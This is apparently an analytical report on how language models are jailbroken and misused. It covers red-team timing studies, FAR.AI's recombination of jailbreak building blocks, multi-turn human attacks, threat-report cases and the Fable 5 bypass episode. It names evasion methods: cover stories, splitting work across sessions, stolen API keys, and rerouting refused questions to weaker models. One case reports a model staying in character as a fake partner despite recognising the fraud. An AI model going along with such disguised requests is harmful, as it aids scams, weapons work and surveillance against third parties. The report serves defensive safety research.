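Davies, who described the institute's work in his talk, calls time a rough measure. His team had spent two years attacking models and already had methods that a newcomer would have to develop. Developers may also give the testers a lot of help. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, models with some protections removed and access to the reasoning of its monitoring systems. It also switched off some defences so the testers could examine others separately. An outside attacker would normally have none of these advantages and might need much longer.

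Attack times can also stay the same while safeguards improve. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The change from seven hours to six is therefore not evidence that safeguards have stopped improving, especially since the two tests covered different subjects.

### Why social media and company reports seem to disagree

People on social media often make every model look easy to break, while some company reports make models look very hard to break. Davies explained that both can be accurate because developers protect some subjects much better than others. His figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content came from the same model. A hobbyist could post a quick jailbreak of that model while the company's report correctly described it as well protected against biological misuse.

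Some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of request. Developers can also more easily block a subject that has few legitimate uses, because doing so inconveniences fewer ordinary users. UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a protected category.

Davies said his team took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break recent models, depending on the developer. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from the institute's contest with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute thinks the effort developers put into safeguards matters much more than capability.

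Strong protection in one subject can also mislead a developer about the others. An expert attacker may need only 10 minutes to succeed in an unprotected subject, even if the model did well in its biology tests.

### Random search and expert choice

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared skilled and unskilled attackers on the same models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

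The team tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and kept those that worked on at least half. Combinations that also passed a second round of 24 requests were then tested on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

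| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The totals understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many tries. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more areas. The expert relied on a few effective building blocks and left out some that made little difference or reduced the chance of success.

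But this skill helped most on models that an unskilled attacker could already break. Random search could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a jailbreak for hacking alone at $24. On the two strongest models, the expert did no better than the program.

Timm and colleagues also examined whether the expert found different weaknesses. They compared the two methods' average success rates for the two weaker models in each of the five areas. These ten combinations of model and area ranked in nearly the same order under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers concluded that the expert had attacked the same weak points more effectively and had not uncovered new kinds of weakness.

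The design of the test made agreement between the expert and the program likely. The expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the program and spread the choices evenly across 23 main strategies, and could not invent a technique or change an attack after seeing the model's reply. The result is good evidence, though from only one person, about how much skill helps in combining known techniques. It is weak evidence about what an expert would do with more freedom, so it does not show that developers could use cheap tests of public techniques to predict where expert attackers in general would get in.

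### How much of the pool was public

Most of the building blocks came from research papers, public code and online communities. Timm and colleagues added a few of their own but do not give the exact share. They usually adapted a public idea instead of copying its wording, because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared texts.

Both methods therefore relied mainly on visible techniques, so the difference between 63 and 385 does not measure the gap between visible and unseen attacks. The random search is closer to a test of what an amateur could do with public ideas and good software than to a test of public jailbreaks exactly as posted. FAR.AI claims in its announcement that a person could find the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine. The attacker would still need software to combine and test them, and the dollar estimates assume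 access to FAR.AI's own tools.

The results are a good reason to test new combinations of a public jailbreak's ingredients instead of blocking only its original text. They also suggest that protecting one subject may leave the underlying techniques usable on others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

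### Attacks that adapt to the model

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because running them at that scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective on the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from a test without the attacks most likely to break them.

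Even for fixed attacks, many combinations could work although none in the sample did. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million combinations.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included adaptive attacks. Its researchers made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get help with 7,826 harmful requests, and three AI judges voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. A developer that tested only fixed versions of public techniques would have missed most of the weaknesses the researchers found.

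The most direct comparison between recombined public techniques and expert invention is on GPT-5.5. FAR.AI also tried its random and expert-chosen combinations on this model and found no universal jailbreak, whereas the UK's AISI had taken six hours to develop one for hacking. This suggests a large gap, but at least part of it may be due to OpenAI updating the safeguards before FAR.AI's test. The two groups also used different requests.

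The two approaches can also have very different costs. At the $520 an hour that Anthropic calculated for its bounty, six hours of expert work would cost about $3,100. FAR.AI's estimate for random search against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, was more than $14,000. The newer model may be harder to break, so the figures don't compare the methods fairly. But an expert attacker need not use random search, so its cost doesn't establish the lowest price of breaking a model.

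### Human conversations and automated attacks

Researchers saw a similar gap in 2024, when most automated tests used a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences built on a small Llama model by hiring experienced red-teamers to attack them. Up to three people worked independently on each request, each with up to 30 minutes and only an ordinary chat window.

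The human attacks reached success rates above 70% against defences that were reported to hold automated single-message attacks to single-digit rates. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks themselves on three of the defences, and the human success rate there was about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six combined. Successful human attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence, and more than 90% of them needed more than one message.

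Automated attacks also didn't reliably show which defence was best. The Cygnet defence resisted them better than a related one, but people broke Cygnet more often than the other. By contrast, FAR.AI found that random search and expert choice exposed the same weak points. The most likely reason for the difference is that the human testers in 2024 could use methods outside the automated set, while FAR.AI's expert couldn't.

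However, the red-teamers found it hard to recover biological knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model, and Li and colleagues had to drop the 30-minute limit for that part of the study. Most of the red-teamers had no technical training in biology, and an attacker with such training might have done better. A developer therefore cannot assume that tests by prompt experts alone will reveal what a biologist could obtain.

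These models are now long out of date, but attacks spread over several messages still often work better than single-message ones. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared the two on 15 newer models. With multiple messages, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points on Gemini 3 Pro. On three Amazon Nova models, the multi-message attacks succeeded less often.

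### When success rates can be compared

Li and colleagues warned readers to compare their human and automated results carefully because the set-ups differed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons make sense only if the two rates describe the same kind of success and each test measures that success accurately.

One published comparison failed the first condition. It gave a new jailbreak method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method generated 392 answers to each request and chose the most promising, while the older one got a single answer. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

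1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. An attack that almost always fails can therefore get a nearly perfect score if the tester counts only the best attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They sent harmful requests to an old Llama model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, using a setting that made the answers vary a lot. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although the two studies did not use identical graders.

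An expert who tries many versions of an attack may likewise get better results than a public jailbreak that a tester runs once, partly because the expert made more attempts. Real attackers can be persistent too, so the success rate over many attempts may be more realistic, unless the developer's monitoring would stop them first. A fair comparison would give the public jailbreak and the expert the same number of attempts.

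The requests and the grading can also be flawed. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's rules, so answering the other nine may not have been a safety failure.

Grading errors distort a success rate in a predictable way. If a is the true rate, the average measured rate is

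T × a + F × (1 − a)

where T is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one model scores 60% and the other 46%.

The same formula suggests that FAR.AI's totals are too low. In a sample checked by people, its automated grader missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and not count as universal. In biology, the grader missed a third of real successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. FAR.AI did count ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the errors can't have been spread evenly.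 Still, they make the count of zero biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 less reassuring. The grader missed similar shares of successes on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between companies.

FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker. UK AISI similarly warns that a model's compliance in its own tests may not reflect the real risk.

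Two accurate results can also seem to conflict because they measure different things. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol. But OpenAI used its own set of jailbreaks and measured the share of requests refused, while FAR.AI counted techniques that worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area. Many separate failures can produce a low refusal rate even if no single technique reaches FAR.AI's threshold.

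### When an old public jailbreak is enough

Some models are so easy to break that none of these differences matters much. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request, and the whole attack took about 15 minutes.

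Two other attacks took the researchers about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time, so ten times as much effort brought no improvement. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. An expert attacker would have no reason to develop anything better, just as criminals keep using old software exploits while they still work, so public jailbreaks are a good guide to what even experts would use on a model like this.

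A regression test with the old jailbreak would have revealed the problem before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new automated attacks. DeepSeek can still add safeguards on its own servers, but it can't change the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded, so the public jailbreak will keep working on those.

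An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can also take the request to a weaker model. UK AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. So for hacking, an unseen attack on the strongest models gives an attacker roughly those few months of progress in capability. An expert attacker has a reason to put effort into such an attack only when the task needs that extra capability.

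## What malicious users have been caught doing

Bounty hunters and hired testers get paid for finding jailbreaks, but for malicious users a jailbreak is only one way to get what they want, such as stolen data, a propaganda network or a working missile. The best records of their methods are the threat reports in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe people they have caught misusing their models.

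### Thirty-seven cases from one developer

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed, with 37 case studies of misuse: ten on surveillance, nine on influence operations, six on hacking, six on conventional weapons, five on biology and one on a dating scam. (It also covers seven Chinese AI companies that copied Claude's abilities, which come up later in this section.) All 37 cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no such misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

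Eight of the cases give an idea of the range.

| Actor | Aim | Way past the safeguards | How Anthropic found it | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, linked by public reporting to the state group Midnight Blizzard | Espionage against Ukraine, European governments and drone makers | None described | Own investigation | Theft of mailboxes, drone software and over 300,000 national identity records |
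| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Extortion | AI access stolen from victims | Own investigation | Theft of over a terabyte of data from one company |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing supporters of a European political movement | Stolen access | Own investigation | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations; a site for looking up supporters by name |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hidden purpose, work split across sessions | Own investigation | A test firing, which apparently failed |
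| A Russian-speaking media manager in the Central African Republic | Pro-Russian propaganda | Neutral wording after objections | Tip from outside investigators | Daily radio broadcasts |
| A platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable | Help with research, some of it on making a virus more dangerous | Resold access; a rival's model when Claude refused | A classifier blocked a grant application | Access again within days of a ban |
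| An Iranian malware developer | Spying on people in Iran | Work split into ordinary programming requests | Own investigation | Surveillance tools, but no live operation seen on Claude |
| A Chinese app studio | Dating fraud | Resold access; instructions that looked like a normal companion app | Own investigation | At least 25,000 people chatted with fake partners in two weeks |

The next table sorts all 37 cases by how the users got past Anthropic's safeguards. A case counts towards a class only if Anthropic describes the method, and it can count towards more than one class.

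| Method | Cases out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Copied public jailbreak | 0 |
| Cover story or harmless wording | 6 |
| Harmful work split into harmless-looking parts | 5 |
| Stolen or resold access | 7 |
| False location or multiple accounts | 12 |
| Less protected or self-hosted model | 4 |
| None described | 15 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Anthropic says the operators of four weapons projects split up the work, but it doesn't give details for each project. One of the seven access cases is a gang that stole access to sell to others. The last row is an upper limit on the cases that needed no bypass, because Anthropic says the operators in all ten surveillance cases tried to get round its detection controls but often doesn't say how.

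Only 11 of the 37 case studies describe a way past the model's refusals or classifiers. In those cases, users disguised the request, split it into parts, asked again after a refusal or went to a less protected model. The other 26 describe only a way around the access controls, or no evasion at all.

### Cover stories and harmless wording

The media manager in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff on their political loyalty and to recommend whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the manager gave them neutral names and kept using them. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, so the manager attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording in much the same way.

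Golchin and Wetter relied on earlier literature for their claim that real attackers avoid obviously harmful language, and these cases partly fill that gap. Some attackers do avoid it, at least after a refusal, but others are very blunt. Someone in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced false stories with Claude named the program "fake_news_3.py", and Iranian propagandists repeatedly told the model which state institution they worked for.

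The company running the dating fraud did not need a new pretext for each message, because its standing instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. No single conversation revealed that the company was charging people who believed they were talking to a human. In a few conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Google has found state groups using cover stories against its Gemini models. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a China-linked user who got help with exploiting software by claiming to be in a hacking competition. After this worked, the user repeated the claim in later requests and got advice on phishing and on tools for controlling hacked websites. An Iranian group posed as university students. According to TechInformed, Google reported in February 2026 that a Chinese state group had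 posed as a security expert.

The China-linked user behaved as we would expect a work-averse attacker to behave, finding one easy pretext that worked and reusing it repeatedly. The pretext was also believable, since many people who ask for such help really are students or competitors. A developer that blocks requests that use it will block those people too.

### Work split into harmless-looking parts

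Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the project into small web-programming tasks and spread them over later sessions.

The engineers in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote guidance code, one did research and one reviewed the code, and no session contained the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the engineers asked Claude what had gone wrong.

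Some projects hardly need to be split into harmless-looking requests because every part already looks routine. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find middlemen who could get European goods into Russia despite trade controls. The work consisted of price requests, supplier searches and tender documents, which any purchasing department might handle.

### Stolen and resold access

A developer's account checks don't stop someone who uses another person's account. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. A thief with a working key can use the model for free or sell the key, and any activity is traced to the key's real owner. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In the ShinyHunters cases, one stolen key lasted about three weeks.

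Another criminal, who had previously robbed hotel booking systems, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker found one method that worked and repeated it with slight changes, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. None of the attempts reached it.

Google has seen the same trade. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), which covers the company's September 2026 findings, describes attackers stealing access to paid AI services. Prices in this market had more than doubled.

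The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminal services that resell jailbroken versions of commercial models. Shen and colleagues had found websites offering jailbreaks and models together as early as 2023. Buyers don't need to understand the jailbreak or even see it, so private jailbreaks aren't only available to experts. A single private technique can serve many unskilled criminals without ever appearing on a forum.

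### Moving to a less protected model

The platform for virologists got around refusals by automatically sending sensitive biology questions to a rival company's model instead of Claude. Its developer also wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

A researcher who wanted to study how bird flu adapts to mammals spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. The safeguards succeeded in limiting what the user gained from the models, though they didn't stop the user. That is probably the most a developer can hope for when other models are available.

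There is much less evidence about malicious use of open-weight models. A Chinese military researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and a consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national surveillance system that then ran on local models. Anthropic learned of both users only because they also used Claude. Someone who downloads a model and does everything on a private computer will not appear in any developer's threat report, however common such use becomes.

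### Requests that need no bypass

OpenAI's recent cases mostly involve scams and propaganda, and much of the work in them is ordinary writing. In October 2026, the company announced it had banned Russian accounts behind a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. OpenAI doesn't serve Russia, so they hid their location with VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

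OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. But Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the centre's staff in Latin America apparently did much of its published research themselves, without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. The Iranian operation in the same announcement placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

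Two cases from August 2026 are similar. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Russian users behind VPNs promoted another think tank. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a Cambodian operation that ran romance, investment and police-impersonation scams.

Criminals in such cases usually add the model to a business they already run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different stages of the work. The harm comes from the whole operation, while the individual requests, such as for a translation or a polite email, would be harmless in most other settings. A developer could not refuse these requests without also refusing a great many honest ones, so better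 jailbreak defences would do little to prevent this misuse.

Anthropic's safeguards also let some requests through by design. Two researchers redesigned toxins with Claude, and the biology classifier did little to hinder them because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons. The research had plausible medical uses, and Anthropic doesn't claim that either researcher meant harm.

### What became of public jailbreaks

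In January 2025, Google reported a handful of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Gemini. Computer Weekly reported that one of the attackers, a state group, copied public prompts and added basic requests for code. The group got some harmless code for converting text between formats. The attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards failed.

Even state groups sometimes try public jailbreaks, which supports fixing those jailbreaks quickly. By November 2025, the methods that Google described as working were cover stories. Attackers may have changed methods after the copied prompts failed, but the difference could also reflect which examples Google chose to publish each time.

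Finding no copied jailbreaks in Anthropic's 37 cases is also weak evidence that copying is rare. If the cases were a random sample, copied jailbreaks could still make up as much as about 8% of misuse (the upper 95% confidence limit). But the sample is far from random, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Someone who pastes an old jailbreak from Reddit is unlikely to meet that standard, and if a classifier blocks the attempt, there may be no operation to write about.

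Anthropic also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This figure is better evidence of what hackers want than a handful of chosen stories. For setting red-team priorities, though, a count of how they got the model's help would be more useful than this count of what they did with it.

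### Attackers who build machinery around the model

The best-known case from 2025 is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November and attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to AI CERTs, a certification company, which notes that some researchers want more independent confirmation. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every type of hacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, worked this way. Free software now provides many of the necessary tools.

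The Russian spies in the first table used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal who used a coding chatbot with a set of written instructions to steal thousands of login details in under six hours.

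Google's assessment of attackers who use AI changed within months. In February 2026, it had seen no breakthrough capabilities among state groups. In the May edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit it believed had been developed with AI. The November edition describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to systems of several agents that work on their own.

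A collection of jailbreak texts would miss most of this. The attackers' advantage came from the software, stored instructions and stolen passwords around the model, and the case studies contain little information about clever wording. Sheahan and Carroll likewise found that old public chats were least reliable for predicting failures in agentic work.

### How real misuse compares with public jailbreaks

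Hobbyists and malicious users do share some techniques. Role-play and false claims of authority are common in public collections, and malicious users relied on the same techniques when they posed as a hacking competitor, a student or a security expert. A red team that practises on public cover stories therefore learns something about real attackers.

Malicious use sometimes resembles a public jailbreak only on the surface. Several Chinese operators told Claude to act as an analyst working for the Chinese government. In a public jailbreak, that role would be a fiction meant to loosen the model's restrictions, but these operators seem to have been describing their own job or their client's.

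Real misuse looks duller in other ways too. Most of the jailbreaks in the research collection described earlier used a cipher, but neither a cipher nor a universal jailbreak, a single text that unlocks every subject, appears in any of Anthropic's 37 case studies. A propagandist who needs 50 political posts has no use for a chemical weapons recipe, so a universal jailbreak would be wasted effort. Most of the requests would also attract little attention if shared publicly, because they were for ordinary material such as employment contracts, grant applications, spreadsheets of suppliers and daily news summaries.

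Anthropic picked its most novel cases, so ordinary misuse is probably even more mundane. Red teams that start with a shocking request and look for a way to make the model comply are therefore practising on an unusual problem. Testers would come closer to most of these cases if they started with a criminal's whole project and used the model for whichever parts it would do.

The seven AI companies that copied Claude are the main exception. They used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, without permission. They particularly wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic tries to protect. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a much larger operation.

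Of the cases in the threat reports, this one is closest to the expert attacker that developers worry about: a well-funded organisation that searches systematically for its own techniques and then uses the best ones at scale. Its aim was commercial, and extracting hidden reasoning is a different problem from getting help with a weapon. But the case shows that some capable attackers search in private and don't always stop at the first public method.

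Malicious users may also give up. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, made little progress against its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another US company. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic benefits commercially if its rivals look bad and Fable's safeguards look strong, so this part of its report warrants some caution.

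### The users that monitoring misses

Threat reports are also subject to streetlight bias. A user appears in one only if the developer notices the activity, investigates it and decides to publish the findings, and careful users are less likely to be noticed.

Many of the people in the 37 cases were easy to identify once someone looked. The Iranian propagandists put their institution's branding on documents, and a Chinese user volunteered that they were an information security officer for the state. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, since more sophisticated users can make their requests look beneficial, and it cannot count those who do so with complete success.

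Some methods also make misuse harder to detect or investigate. The virologists' platform used a service that keeps no copy of users' conversations, which leaves investigators little to examine. Activity under a stolen key looks like a legitimate customer's. Splitting is probably undercounted too, since the standard monitor in Brown and colleagues' test missed most attacks that spread a task across several conversations. The five cases in the table may therefore represent many more.

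Investigators' choices also affect the results. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. All five of its biology cases involved users evading its regional restrictions. People in restricted countries have to disguise their location, which gives a monitor something to detect. A researcher with the same plans in a country that Anthropic serves could use their real name and location, so the account would not look unusual.

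Each company also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) acknowledges that OpenAI is only one part of a larger system. If an attacker uses one model for planning, another for code and a third for images, each developer may see only a part of the work that looks fairly innocent.

Threat reports are useful because monitoring records private use, which public forums do not. None of the people in these cases volunteered a jailbreak for inspection. They include spies linked to a well-known Russian state group and engineers working on ballistic missiles, so monitoring evidently catches more than careless amateurs. It can also show what attackers wanted, what they did after a refusal and whether the model's help was useful to them. Developers learned about stolen keys and automatic switching between models largely by watching real users, since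 bounties and public collections contain almost nothing about either.

The reports are therefore strong evidence about the methods they describe, but much weaker evidence that a method they don't mention is rare or that the best attackers resemble those who got caught.

Developers could measure part of this bias with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public information as its sources of leads. If monitoring and outside partners find operations independently, the total number is roughly

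a × b / c

where a is the number that monitoring finds, b the number that partners find, and c the number that both find. Suppose monitoring finds 40 operations and partners find ten, of which monitoring had already caught four. Monitoring then seems to catch about 40% of operations, and the total is about 100.

Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed for such an estimate. But at least two of its influence cases began with outside tips, one from the investigators in the Central African case and one from OpenAI about a campaign in Kenya, so its own monitoring had apparently missed both. Clumsy operations are easier for everyone to find, and an attacker who escapes both the monitors and the partners isn't counted in a, b or c, so the estimate would probably be too low even with those numbers.

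## The Fable 5 suspension: how one reported bypass set priorities

In June 2026, a report of one bypass led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide for almost three weeks. Officials had a concrete finding but only rough estimates of what other attackers could do. People in that position tend to anchor, which means they let the first figure or example they see dominate a wider judgement.

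### From a test at Amazon to a worldwide suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive use.

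Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him.

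*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. In both accounts, officials heard about the bypass from a large company with its own researchers rather than from a hobbyist's post. Neither mentions Pliny's public claims about the same model.

On Friday 12 June, senior officials met to discuss the model, then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They urged him to withdraw the model, and he asked for more time and information. A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to the company said the administration did not beg, and that it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline without any details of the threat.

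The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic, from using either model without government permission. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

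On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### What the bypass unlocked

The most detailed description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic privately gave her Amazon's paper. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to Willison (2026), who quotes The Atlantic.

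In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked for a security review but complied when they presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing patches.

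Several malicious users in Anthropic's case studies also reworded refused requests in harmless terms. But in Amazon's test the harmless description may have been accurate, because people who defend software ask for such repairs every day. Moussouris therefore doesn't count the result as a bypass.

Anthropic described one of the outputs as code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on such demonstrations, which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same code, since a script that checks a patch usually has to try to trigger the flaw.

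Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. An attacker would therefore have gained little or nothing from the outputs in the report.

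This comparison doesn't show the most the bypass could do. Known and planted flaws are convenient for a test because researchers can tell at once whether the model has found them, but weaker models are also more likely to find them. To learn whether the bypass unlocked the unusual abilities of Mythos 5, someone would have to try it on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such abilities, but it doesn't describe such a test.

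### Whether the bypass justified a recall

The administration described a much more serious problem. A senior official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Nobody has published the other five companies' findings. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and said the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

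Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Others in the White House remembered Amodei comparing the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and could not understand why he would leave the model online. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

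Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch, and the company had warned at the time that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, new releases by all the leading developers would essentially stop. This is a convincing objection to a general rule, because the UK's AISI has found even universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

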